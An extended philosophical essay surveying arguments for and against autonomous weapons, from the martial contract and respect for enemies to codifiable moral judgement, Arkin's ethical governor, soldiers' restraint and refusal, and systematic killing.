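Skerker and colleagues start from the premise that everyone has a duty to help protect other people's rights. People mostly fulfill this duty by supporting institutions such as police forces, both by paying taxes and by giving up certain rights. A police officer who follows proper procedure and arrests you on suspicion doesn't wrong you, even if you turn out to be innocent, because you have ceded to the police your right not to be detained by them. This gives the officer permission to detain you. The duty extends to foreign institutions, so a tourist has to obey the local police.

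Armies also protect people's rights, and Skerker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to them. On their model, a soldier who enlists gives up his right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers and gains permission to target them. He need not say or think this, because the permission comes with the role he has accepted. The contract cannot favour the just side, since no authority can settle which side that is. They therefore reach Walzer's moral equality of combatants without relying on his claim about danger.

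The permission is narrow. A soldier cedes his right to life only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war and fight for a "basically just" state, one that largely respects its inhabitants' rights and enforces the law fairly. He does not waive the right altogether, so a civilian who shoots him still wrongs him, as does a soldier who makes him suffer needlessly. The model covers combat troops, such as gunners, but not support staff, such as cooks. Skerker and colleagues apply it only to volunteers and leave aside the more complex argument that conscripts would need.

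Their argument against autonomous weapons runs as follows:

1. A soldier may target an enemy soldier without wronging him only because the enemy has ceded the right not to be targeted.
2. People can cede this right only to someone capable of bearing duties.
3. A machine cannot bear duties, because it cannot grasp the value of a human life.
4. So soldiers have not ceded the right to machines.
5. A soldier's permission to kill does not allow him to hand the killing over to something that could not hold the permission itself.
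6. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers breaks the martial contract and wrongs them, even if the weapon never errs.

### What it takes to hold a permission

Skerker and colleagues think that only someone who can bear duties can hold a permission, because having a permission means being able to choose whether to use it. To bear duties, a person must be able to act freely and intentionally, understand roughly how her actions affect others, and respond to reasons. She must also be morally mature. A landlord shows this maturity when she has the right to evict a tenant but delays because he fell behind on the rent through serious illness. A little boy who refrains from hitting his brother because he fears punishment is obedient but not yet mature.

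A machine could follow the laws of war, but Skerker and colleagues doubt that it could understand them as moral rules, different in kind from the rules of a game. They think people learn what a life is worth from their own case. We know that we will die, and we care about projects we have chosen and struggled with, so we can see that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. A machine has no such experience, so they consider it worse placed to understand this than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

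This is a claim about what machines can feel, and Skerker and colleagues find the alternative incredible but don't claim to rule it out. If a machine did come to value its own existence and that of others, soldiers could in principle cede rights to it.

Skerker and colleagues add that an enemy would also wrong soldiers by sending an army of trained dogs, children, mental patients with violent hallucinations, or sociopaths who enjoy killing. None of these can hold the permission to kill. A missile officer on a submarine can hold it, although he never sees the people he kills. He decides on the target, knows that an enemy could attack him and his country in the same way, and is capable of feeling the weight of what he has done. He doesn't have to actually feel it. This is how they distinguish autonomous weapons from long-range weapons that people control.

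The comparison with child soldiers is weak, because sending children into battle is wrong mainly for what it does to the children. The comparison with sociopaths raises a different problem, because an ordinary army probably contains a few. It implies that if one of them shoots the gunner, he wrongs him, while the man beside him, with the same orders and the same rifle, would not. The gunner could not tell the two apart, and it is odd for his rights to depend on the difference.

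The argument depends mostly on step 5, which has little support. Skerker and colleagues point out that a client who lets an accountant see her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm. But the other firm's accountants can bear duties, so the example doesn't show that the capacity to bear duties is what counts. Sending them the records is wrong because she did not agree to it. If her own accountant runs the figures through tax software, which cannot bear duties, he normally does nothing wrong. A patient may likewise allow a surgeon to use a machine that makes some of the cuts by itself, without ceding anything to the machine.

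So soldiers might cede to enemy officers a right that covers the use of machines. To rule this out, Skerker and colleagues would have to show that the soldiers' tacit agreement excludes weapons that choose their own targets. Another of their examples comes closer to showing this. A business executive cannot hand over his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter, because his company trusts him to use his judgement and she has little. If soldiers trust each other to use judgement in the same way, using a machine breaks the terms of their agreement. But a soldier following the uniform rule is supposed to use very little judgement about whether the person in front of him should die.

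### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow had already argued, in *Robots and respect*, that killing by machine leaves out something enemies owe each other. He relied on Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), where Nagel argued that even in war, whatever we do to a person should be "aimed at him as a subject" and should express an attitude to him, not just to his situation. For Sparrow, checking whether someone is a legitimate target is part of this, because we acknowledge his humanity when we allow that he might have a right not to be attacked. On this view, nobody acknowledges his humanity if a machine does the checking.

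Sparrow himself questioned whether the robot is more than the officer's means of killing, and he compared it with familiar weapons. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know who is there, and a person who lays a mine cannot know whom it will kill. If they can still stand in the right relationship to their victims, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow notes that the comparison might instead make us more uneasy about mines. He also finds it hard to call a machine a mere tool while its advocates praise its ability to make complex decisions.

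Sparrow appeals to convention, using the treatment of the dead as his example. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, yet people widely regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone now expresses contempt too, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. He concedes that the argument will no longer hold if people get used to such weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines.

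Jenkins and Purves replied in 2016, in an article also called *Robots and respect*, that there is no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. They thought that if an army may send soldiers on a mission, and machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is compatible with respect. According to their later paper with Skerker, Sparrow answered that looking only at the civilians spared is a mistake, since some weapons are evil in themselves. The three were unconvinced, because weapons such as poison gas and napalm are thought evil for their cruelty, and a bullet from a machine is no crueller than one from a soldier.

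Skerker and colleagues also read Nagel differently, and think he was concerned with why the victim is a target. On this reading, an attacker respects a man by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and not for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. A machine could meet that standard by attacking only armed soldiers. The standard fits a gunner better than a conscripted cook, who did not choose to become a soldier.

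In their later paper, Jenkins and Purves came to agree with Sparrow that killing by machine is disrespectful, but they trace the disrespect to the broken contract. A volunteer wounded by an enemy soldier cannot reasonably resent him, since both accepted the same terms, but a volunteer wounded by a machine can reasonably resent the officer who sent it.

### Too simple or too clever

Robillard gives the bluntest reply to all such arguments in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017). He holds that a machine either is or isn't a moral agent. If it is, it is responsible for what it does, and we may wrong it by sending it to fight for us, reprogramming it or turning it off. If it isn't, the people who built and deployed it are responsible, so far as they knew or should have known what would happen. Some deaths will be accidents that nobody could have foreseen,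 but existing weapons already cause such accidents.

Robillard compares an autonomous weapon to an institution. The weapon carries out decision procedures that people have written, and he thinks it makes no moral difference whether software or an office building full of workers carries them out. In the longer article on which the piece draws, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he calls his opponents' view incoherent because they imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but has no responsibility for them. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly treats these weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made.

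Robillard was answering the claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's killings, and he wrote before the martial contract paper appeared. But his reply also threatens step 5, because if the machine only executes human decisions, the officer has not handed the killing over to anything. Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers have no contract with the people who design weapons, since otherwise the enemy could target an elderly engineer for having worked on an aircraft thirty years earlier. This deals with the designers but not with the officer who launches the weapon, because enemy soldiers are supposed to have a contract with people like him.

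They consider the problem more fully as a dilemma raised by an anonymous referee. If an autonomous weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only a tool that a person uses to kill. If it is advanced enough to follow them, it must be capable of moral agency, so soldiers can cede rights to it. Neither kind of machine would break the contract.

Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple machines. For advanced ones, they reply that a machine could follow the rules well without being a moral agent, because soldiers break the rules through three kinds of mistake:

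- Empirical mistakes concern the facts, as when a soldier takes a camera for a gun.
- Practical mistakes occur when someone has judged correctly but carries out the decision badly, perhaps by reacting too late, or by missing through fatigue and hitting a bystander.
- Moral mistakes occur when someone knows the facts but weighs the moral considerations wrongly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company of soldiers breaks the rules 20 times in a thousand engagements, through 12 empirical, 6 practical and 2 moral mistakes. In the same number of engagements, a machine might make 3 empirical, 1 practical and 6 moral mistakes. It would break the rules half as often as the soldiers but make three times as many moral mistakes.

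This shows that a machine can have a good record without moral understanding, but not that such a machine is more than a means. Skerker and colleagues say that the machine's "intermediate" agency prevents the officer from counting as the person who targets its victims, yet they fault Sparrow for a very similar step. In criticizing him, they doubt that a machine could come between an officer and the people it kills unless it were a full moral agent, and the same doubt applies to their own argument.

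The example of trained dogs suggests that the doubt is justified. A dog has more agency than a missile and less than a person, so intermediate agents do exist, contrary to Robillard's strict either-or. But when a handler sets a dog on someone, we say that the handler attacked him. The dog's agency doesn't break the link between the handler and the attack, even if the dog picks one man out of a group.

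Skerker and colleagues' concession about simple machines also matters for status rules, because a machine can apply the uniform rule with hardly any decisions of its own. If a weapon does little more than match a shape to a stored pattern, as the Harpy does with radar signals, then it seems to be a simple machine, and the officer who launches it does the killing. The line between simple and advanced is unclear, because Skerker and colleagues might say that a machine choosing one uniformed man among several already targets him. Their objection fits better with a machine that weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, since that clearly involves more than detecting a uniform.

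### A contract between states

A different version of the contract allows more room for machines. *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience* (Benbaji, 2011) argues that the legal equality of soldiers becomes a moral equality if three conditions hold. The equal rules must be better for every decent state and its people than unequal ones. They must be fair, meaning that they neither create nor maintain unjust inequalities of power. And soldiers must accept them by taking on the role. If all three conditions are met, soldiers have waived their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, even in an unjust war.

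Benbaji treats acceptance as a social fact that does not depend on what a soldier privately thinks. He compares it to marriage. If the law allows divorce, a religious couple who believe that marriage is indissoluble have still entered a marriage that either of them can end. He extends this to reluctant conscripts, who did decide to join, if only to avoid punishment. So the cook accepted the rules only as a man accepts a mugger's terms by handing over his wallet. Benbaji recognises that this leaves open whether such acceptance has any moral force.

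He bases the case for equality on obedience. States need armies that will fight when ordered, but they could not expect soldiers to obey if doing so violated their enemies' rights. In one version of his theory, equal rules solve this by moving responsibility for an unjust war from the soldiers to their state, much as we blame a state and not its executioner for putting an innocent person to death.

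A machine has no duties to be released from, so it can obey without this arrangement. But if the state is responsible for the gunner's death either way, it seems to matter less whether a soldier or a machine kills him. The contract could then cover machines if permitting them would be fair and would benefit all decent states. The answer would depend on evidence about their effects, not on whether a machine can value a life.

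There are reasons to think the permission does not pass to a machine. Benbaji argues against unequal rules partly because aggressive governments would respond by using more propaganda to persuade their soldiers that their wars were just. A government with an army of machines would have no soldiers to persuade, and its neighbours might feel less secure. Sparrow adds that wars become more likely when a state can fight without risking its own troops, though he thinks the same of remotely piloted weapons. Fairness could also be a problem if only rich states could afford the machines, though this is already true of aircraft carriers.

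*War by Agreement*, by Benbaji and Statman, extends the theory to the laws of war as a whole. States act for their citizens, who authorise them by accepting their laws, and the resulting treaties change people's moral rights. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people under an authoritarian government may accept its laws out of fear or habit. Such acceptance seems too weak to let a dictator sign away their right to life. Benbaji and Statman could say that his signature counts only if decent citizens would have agreed to the same terms, but then the treaty would bind his people whether he signed it or not, and it is hard to see what the contract would add.

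*Duels and War* likewise observes that the theory is modeled on wars between decent states. Skerker and colleagues restrict their contract to states that are basically just. If the invaders serve a brutal dictatorship, the gunner has ceded nothing to them. Their riflemen have no permission to kill him, so the question of whether it passes to their machines does not arise.

### Can a revisionist use the objection?

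Revisionists think the gunner never gave up the right not to be attacked. *Benbaji on killing in war and 'the war convention'* (2010) argues that soldiers on the just side have not accepted laws of war that treat both sides equally, and that accepting them would not waive this right. McMahan makes the same point with the example of a young Pole who enlists to resist the Nazis. If the revisionists are right, the invaders wrong the gunner for the same reason whether they send a rifleman or a machine.

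Revisionists cannot use the martial contract to protect the invaders either. Suppose the defenders send a machine against an invader who volunteered, knowing that the war was unjust. On McMahan's view, the invader's own conduct made him lose his right not to be killed. He did not give it to anybody, so it makes no difference whether his killer could have received it. A revisionist might reply that a person is liable only to certain kinds of harm, so this invader may be liable to a soldier's bullet but not to a machine's. But the revisionist would then have to explain what makes the machine's bullet worse, and the martial contract cannot help, because its explanation assumes that the invader's right was his to cede.

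Skerker and colleagues partly anticipate this. Some of them think that equality is part of the deep morality of war, but they say their argument doesn't depend on proving it, because they want to account for people's aversion to killing by machine. People who believe in equality will feel that aversion whether or not the belief is correct. One of the group, who has worked with the American military throughout his career, reports that service personnel overwhelmingly accept equality with conventional enemies. The group leaves open whether its objection outweighs the good that autonomous weapons might do, and says it has not shown these weapons to be wrong in all cases.

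If combatants are not moral equals, this argument explains the aversion to autonomous weapons but doesn't justify it. Similarly, if a man wrongly believes that his aunt promised him her house, his belief explains why he resents her leaving it to his sister, but it doesn't justify his resentment.

Shared beliefs can still matter if people rely on them, so revisionists could restate the objection. They already defend the ban on attacking civilians partly as a useful convention. They could say that soldiers on both sides expect a human to choose whom to kill, and that an army that leaves the choice to a machine breaks a useful convention.

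It isn't clear that soldiers have this expectation. Their belief in equality is evidence that they think enemies may kill each other, but not that they have any view about machines. Sparrow's survey measured public opinion, and the public can oppose a weapon without soldiers relying on a rule against it. Even one of the three philosophers who proposed the martial contract says he finds death by robot no worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

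Even if the convention exists, a revisionist would think it justified only if it reduced wrongful killing, as the ban on attacking civilians does. But Skerker and colleagues designed their objection for machines that never err, and such machines might kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers would. At the supply depot, for example, the defenders' commander would be sacrificing three of his own soldiers to keep the convention.

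The convention might still prevent other harms. Soldiers who felt betrayed by the use of machines might take revenge on prisoners, and governments might start more wars if they could fight without risking troops. Skerker and colleagues give no evidence for either effect, since their objection was meant to hold whatever the consequences. A revisionist who relied on these effects would be making a different objection, which would fail if the effects were small.

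He would also have to give up their account of who may resent whom. The gunner may resent both the invader who shoots him and the officer who sends a machine, because both attack him unjustly. The guilty volunteer cannot complain merely because a defender's rifle or machine killed him. If the killing broke a convention, the complaint belongs to everyone the convention protects, not to him in particular.

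Sparrow's argument is easier for a revisionist to accept because it does not require soldiers to have given anything up. Being liable to be killed does not make someone liable to degrading treatment, and an army should respect even a guilty volunteer's corpse. If sending a machine against him expresses contempt, he can object to that whether or not he still has a right to life. The gunner can make the same objection, as well as the much more serious one that the invaders are killing him unjustly.

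But the complaint must be weighed against the lives the machine would save. The commander at the depot would have to let three innocent soldiers die to avoid showing contempt for men who were mostly liable to be killed. Armies do accept some risk to treat enemies decently, for example when they take prisoners, but then the prisoners' lives are usually at stake too. The men at the depot would die whether the commander sent the platoon or the machine.

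## What does a soldier's judgement add to the rules?

The comparison at the depot assumed that a platoon and a machine would kill the same ten invaders. They might not, because the uniform rule determines only whom soldiers may attack. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I gives combatants a right to take part in hostilities, and no article orders them to use it against anyone in particular. A defender who sees the cook running away in his apron and lets him go has broken no rule of war, though he may have disobeyed his sergeant, which is a matter for his own army.

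Soldiers can decide whether the rules allow a shot and then whether to take it. A machine makes the second decision only if someone programs it to, and the simplest instruction is to attack every target the rules allow. More people would then die under the same law, including some whom soldiers would have spared.

MacIntosh (2017), a philosopher who defends autonomous weapons, thinks that deploying a robot is ethically much like deploying a soldier, who may be more or less obedient or morally discerning. Elsewhere MacIntosh hopes that robots could become "perfect administrators and enforcers of law". A machine might well enforce a prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, but nobody can enforce a permission. A machine that never fired at a soldier would comply with the uniform rule as fully as one that killed every soldier it found, so its owner has to decide how much of the permission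 to use.

### Soldiers who held their fire

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer retells several stories of restraint from soldiers' own writings. The English poet Robert Graves was sniping in the First World War when he saw a German taking a bath behind the lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. George Orwell, fighting Franco's army in Spain, held his fire when a man ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. He wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but this was visibly a "fellow-creature". Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu offered the shot to a corporal, who didn't want it either.

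Walzer does not claim that firing would have broken any rule, since a soldier in the bath is still a soldier. But he thinks the refusals help us understand the rules, because they remind us that the man in the sights has a right to life, like anyone else, and that something has to explain how he lost it.

Revisionists should be careful with these stories. McMahan counts sleeping soldiers as liable because they are taking part in one continuing attack, and the same reasoning would apply to a man in the bath. Graves and Orwell were moved because their enemies looked vulnerable or faintly ridiculous, but that is no evidence about liability. If the man with the trousers was a convinced volunteer for Franco, deep morality gave Orwell little reason to spare him.

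Mercy toward a vulnerable enemy is worth more when an invader shows it than when a defender does. An invader who can't bring himself to shoot a defending gunner in his bath avoids a serious wrong, whatever his reason. A defender who spares an invader in the same position may only leave his comrades with one more enemy to fight.

In Paul Scharre's story, soldiers' judgement agrees with deep morality much more clearly. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, opens *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, with a patrol in Afghanistan in 2004. Drone Wars UK's *Book review* retells the story. While his team was taking cover, a girl of five or six walked in a loop around them with a couple of goats. She had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. According to Scharre, the law let the team shoot her because she was taking part in hostilities, and her age made no difference.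 The men had no doubt that shooting her would be wrong, so they moved off and regrouped somewhere safer.

A child of five is not morally responsible for the danger she creates, so on McMahan's account she is not liable. The team could tell this from her age alone. Soldiers can correct the law when they can see that a person is innocent, but nobody could have seen that the cook had joined the army to stay out of prison. The team was also able to leave. If they had been trapped, with fighters closing in on the position she was reporting, sparing her might have led to several of their deaths, and the right choice would have been much less obvious.

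Scharre worries that a robot programmed to follow the law exactly would have shot the girl. An engineer who had heard the story could program the robot never to attack children, and that would be a good instruction, but someone first had to see that shooting her would be wrong.

### Refusing to fight

Soldiers can also refuse to serve, and revisionists have more reason to care about this than about mercy in battle. An invader who refuses to fight avoids committing the wrongs that the concession leaves unpunished, and he breaks no law of war, though he may well break his own country's law. The concession would be much harder to accept if the laws of war required him to kill the gunner.

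In 1539, long before the revisionists, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that a subject must not fight in a war that seems patently unjust to him, even if his prince orders him to and even if his conscience is mistaken. Most recruits are less sure that their war is unjust. McMahan thinks such doubt favours refusal, though people often conclude that a recruit in doubt should obey because his government knows more than he does.

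A simple model with invented numbers shows how such an argument could go. Suppose a recruit expects to kill one innocent person if his war is unjust, and to save one if it is just. Let *q* be the chance that the war is unjust, and let killing an innocent person be *w* times as bad as failing to save one. Fighting is then better only if 1 − *q* > *wq*, or *q* < 1/(1 + *w*). If the two wrongs are equally bad, he should fight when the war is more likely to be just than unjust. If killing is three times as bad, he should fight only when the chance that the war is unjust is below a quarter.

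Few recruits could start out that confident if McMahan is right that most soldiers in history have fought without a just cause. But the model doesn't always favour refusal. A recruit whose country has just been invaded has very good evidence that he would be fighting for the right side, and if the invaders are massacring people, he may save many more than he kills.

States leave little room for such reasoning. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that only people who object to all wars qualify as conscientious objectors, and courts in most countries apply a similar rule. Soldiers refuse anyway, and governments sometimes encourage enemy soldiers to do so. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine's president argued that Russian soldiers should refuse to take part.

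A machine cannot take McMahan's advice to refuse to fight in an unjust war. He hopes the prospect of refusal might deter such wars, but it would matter less to a government that had replaced most of its infantry with machines. The loss is easy to exaggerate, since McMahan himself says that most soldiers who suspect their war is unjust go on fighting. Refusals can still matter, though, because an army may stop functioning when only part of it deserts.

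Replacing invading soldiers with machines would also spare people from doing wrong, because governments would draw fewer of them into killing people like the gunner. Erich Riesen, who wrote the essay on the Blog of the APA, makes a related argument about just wars. He extends Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk from death to moral and psychological harm, so that an army should also avoid exposing its soldiers to needless guilt and trauma. He would like responsibility for mistakes to move from young soldiers to commanders, manufacturers and governments, and he thinks it is better for many people to carry a little blame than for one person to carry a lot. Revisionists might welcome moving responsibility upwards, because they think leaders bear much of the responsibility for unjust wars. Spreading blame is less attractive, since a person who carries only a little may not feel guilty enough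 to refuse.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, tried to explain why machines could never replace soldiers' judgement, however good the technology became. They give two arguments, and the first concerns whether anyone could turn moral judgement into a program. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post by the legal philosopher John Danaher, sets it out in steps:

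1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second step, Purves and colleagues rely mainly on other philosophers. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral judgement consists in applying general principles at all. People who believe in principles often accept part of the point. Brad Hooker, for example, thinks morality consists of the rules with the best consequences, but says seeing whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

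The first step is weaker. Danaher points out that a machine can learn from a large set of sample cases without anyone stating the principles behind them. He also mentions the more speculative possibility of copying a human brain in software. He distrusts claims about what computers can never do, because they tend to turn out false. His point about learning has become stronger since 2015, because nobody gave the language models recently tested on the laws of war a complete list of moral principles. People can still deny that these models judge anything, but they need a better reason than engineers' inability to write the rules down.

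The argument also applies differently to a soldier's two decisions, which are whether the rules permit an attack and whether to use that permission. The uniform rule is already a code, and revisionists recommend it because soldiers judge liability so poorly. A machine can apply it without the judgement that Purves and colleagues have in mind. But that judgement might help with the second decision. For example, a soldier might spare an enemy who is holding up his trousers, and a military lawyer would be unlikely to draft an exception for that case.

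Riesen replies that an autonomous weapon doesn't need to judge anything, because people can decide in advance what counts as surrender or how much collateral damage is acceptable. Whether the machine carries out those judgements reliably is an empirical question that philosophy alone can't answer. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes Burri, who adds that a conscientious commander could use machines only where they can identify sufficient conditions for a morally permissible killing. Even Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than most critics admit.

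Burri's condition is stricter than it looks, because revisionists hold that an enemy uniform is not enough to make killing permissible. A uniform might come close to being enough if the enemy were an army of volunteers who knew that their cause was unjust. But a machine that detected every uniform perfectly would still fail Burri's condition against an army of deceived conscripts.

### Acting for the right reasons

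The second argument, from Purves and colleagues, is that even if a machine chose correctly every time, it would not be acting for the right reasons. They give the example of a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group, but who only ever kills legitimate targets. Many people would think there was something wrong with what he does, and with an army that knowingly sent him. They make the same point about a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons.

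Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. On most accounts, acting for a reason requires regarding a fact as counting in favour of the act, and they deny that a machine can do this. They connect this argument with the traditional requirement that those who wage a just war have the right intention. Philosophers usually apply the requirement to the decision to go to war, but Purves and colleagues extend it to individual killings.

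Purves and colleagues do not conclude that using such weapons is always wrong. They consider the machines' lack of reasons a serious objection, but one that other considerations can outweigh, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept an odd consequence. If engineers developed a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, the objection would apply to this mine and not to an ordinary one, because only the new mine would choose whom to kill. They reply that the new mine could still be better overall, since it would spare civilians. But one might reasonably ask why the improvement had created a new objection.

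Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, answers that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. He thinks it is better to send a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason than regular troops who will probably act for the right one. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also reject the argument.

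*When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), a chapter Jenkins later co-wrote, fits poorly with that argument. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it argues that only moral agents can be subject to deontological requirements, the kind that can forbid an act whatever its results. Robots are probably not moral agents, so they should simply bring about the best consequences, although this may not make it permissible to build them. If that is right, the requirement to act for the right reasons applies to the people who build and launch the machine, and the machine cannot break it.

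Revisionists have a further difficulty with the argument. On their view, if the defenders may kill the cook, it is because he shares responsibility for an unjust attack. But a defender who follows the uniform rule shoots him because he is in uniform. If permissible killing required acting on the reason that justifies it, neither soldiers nor machines following that rule could permissibly kill him. The requirement would have to be weaker. Perhaps a soldier need only follow the rule because he thinks it is the best available guide to who is liable, and be ready to stop when it is plainly wrong. Scharre's team met both conditions. A commander who launches a machine can follow the rule for that reason, but once he has lost contact with the machine, he can't stop it when the rule is plainly wrong.

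### How soldiers use their judgement

The freedom that let Scharre's team spare the girl also lets soldiers take revenge, panic or look away. Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, based his case for autonomous weapons largely on these failings. According to Schieman (2022), he argued that machines would not feel anger, fear or frustration, could be more cautious about collateral harm, and would be free of some of the biases that distort human judgement.

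Arkin's main evidence was an anonymous US Army survey. In 2006 a mental health advisory team from the Army Surgeon General's office asked 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq about their mental health, their attitudes to Iraqi noncombatants, their own conduct, and whether they would report a comrade.

| What the troops reported | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
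| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants, either by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. That supports Arkin's suggestion that emotion is part of the problem, although anger and misconduct might share a cause, such as heavy fighting.

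Don Howard, a philosopher who defends Arkin's general approach in Dakota Digital Review's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, calls the number of war crimes in the survey staggering. The figures are alarming, but they come from American troops in one insurgency, where the enemy wore civilian clothes and anyone might be carrying a bomb. Most of them concern attitudes, and the admitted mistreatment did not include killing, though people may hide their worst conduct even in an anonymous survey. There are also no matching figures for the times when troops could lawfully have fired and chose not to, so the survey cannot show whether soldiers' judgement does more harm than good overall.

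Many of the mistakes that kill civilians involve no cruelty. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, cite research that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification. In 2010 an American air strike in Uruzgan province hit three vehicles that the attackers took to be carrying Taliban fighters towards a special forces team, and killed as many as 23 civilians. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the incident to argue against the view that civilian deaths are acceptable whenever the attackers comply with the law. The incident also shows that a decision to fire can involve many people and still rest on a false belief. Better sensors might have done more to protect the people in those vehicles than better moral judgement.

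### Programming restraint

Arkin and Howard think engineers can build restraint into a machine. Howard's main reason is that a robot has no life to protect, so it can wait where a soldier might justifiably shoot first. American forces bombed the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Howard thinks a drone with Arkin's governor would not have attacked it, because the drone's list of forbidden targets would have included the hospital's coordinates.

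Riesen adds that machines could use nonlethal weapons where soldiers would risk their lives by doing so. He mentions John Canning's proposal for a machine that attacks weapons without killing the people holding them, so that a civilian who kept a gun for protection would lose the gun. This would protect many of the people revisionists worry about, including the cook, without asking the machine to judge anyone's liability.

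Limiting autonomous weapons to attacking only people who are shooting also weakens the argument about codifiability. No list could cover every sight that might stop a soldier from firing, but a machine with this limit wouldn't need one. It would spare the bather, the man with the trousers, the smoker and the girl with the goats, though its owners would have to accept the military disadvantages that Sparrow described.

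Howard acknowledges that other militaries could make "fire" the default. Restraint in software lasts only as long as the people who control the software want it to, whereas Lussu's corporal declined the shot without being ordered to. A government that wanted its soldiers to kill prisoners would have to persuade or frighten a great many people, any of whom might refuse, warn a journalist or miss on purpose, but it would need only a few programmers to make its machines do the same.

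Suppose each soldier in a group of ten has an independent 20% chance of objecting to an order that morality forbids. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Ten machines running the same program would all hold fire or all attack. The 89% figure is too high for real groups, because soldiers influence one another, and the survey in Iraq suggests that many would keep quiet. Objecting doesn't always help the victim either, as Graves's sergeant showed. Software has the advantage that one update could give every machine a good rule, such as one that protects children, whereas every patrol has to make Scharre's choice for itself.

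Howard's proposal might restore some variety. He wants to supplement Arkin's rules with machines that learn moral habits from experience, roughly as children do, and he would value moral differences between these machines as we value them between people. Arkin objects that nobody could predict what such a machine would do or reconstruct why it did it. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that their explanations are often rationalisations. This may be true, but armies work hard to make soldiers more predictable, so they are unlikely to want less predictable weapons.

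### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz accept that anger and hatred cause atrocities, but they object that Arkin's argument leaves out the atrocities people commit calmly as part of a system. They think autonomous weapons would make these more likely, because the weapons sort people into categories and process them quickly, and because the people around the machines would gradually stop exercising judgement.

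The psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres, identified three processes that weaken moral inhibitions. Authorisation lets a person leave the moral question to whoever gave the order. Routinisation divides the killing into small technical tasks, so that he has fewer occasions to ask the question. Dehumanisation makes morality seem not to apply to the victims, and Kelman thought that it also diminishes the killer, who stops acting on his own values.

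Their examples differ greatly in seriousness, and they deny that autonomous weapons are morally comparable to genocide. American commanders in Vietnam measured success by the number of enemy dead. The pressure to raise this number encouraged soldiers to count people as enemies on very weak evidence, such as a conical hat or the loose black clothes that many villagers wore. In the later American drone campaigns, officials first justified strikes as attacks on confirmed, top-ranking terrorists, but standards slipped as killing became routine. Barack Obama said afterwards that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

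Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would strengthen all three processes. The computer would become the authority, since operators tend to defer to systems they do not understand, which is known as automation bias. Different people would design, program and launch the weapon, and none of them would need to think about the person it attacks. The weapon would represent that person as a pattern of data. Renic and Schwarz think the uncertain moments in war are valuable because someone may stop and ask whether the rules allow too many people to be attacked, and a machine passes through those moments in seconds.

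Revisionists believe that the uniform rule always covers too many people. Their advice to soldiers therefore works only if soldiers remember that the rule is a rough guide and can still be shocked by what it permits. A commander who has watched machines apply it thousands of times may find that harder to remember.

But the history supports Renic and Schwarz less directly than they suggest. People did the shooting in Vietnam and approved the drone strikes. These cases show that systems wear down human judgement, so keeping a person in the system does not guarantee that judgement survives. Soldiers under pressure to raise the body count stretched the definition of an enemy themselves. A program with a fixed definition would not do this, although an officer under the same pressure could quickly rewrite the definition.

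Howard also disputes the idea that drone operators are remote killers. He says they often watch a target for hours, see his wife and children, and get to know him far better than an artillery officer or most infantrymen could, which he thinks helps to explain operators' high rates of trauma. If he is right, replacing piloted drones with autonomous ones would remove some of the closest attention that anyone in a modern war pays to an individual enemy. One of Howard's students suggested instead that, if operating drones dehumanises the operator, the answer is to remove the operator.

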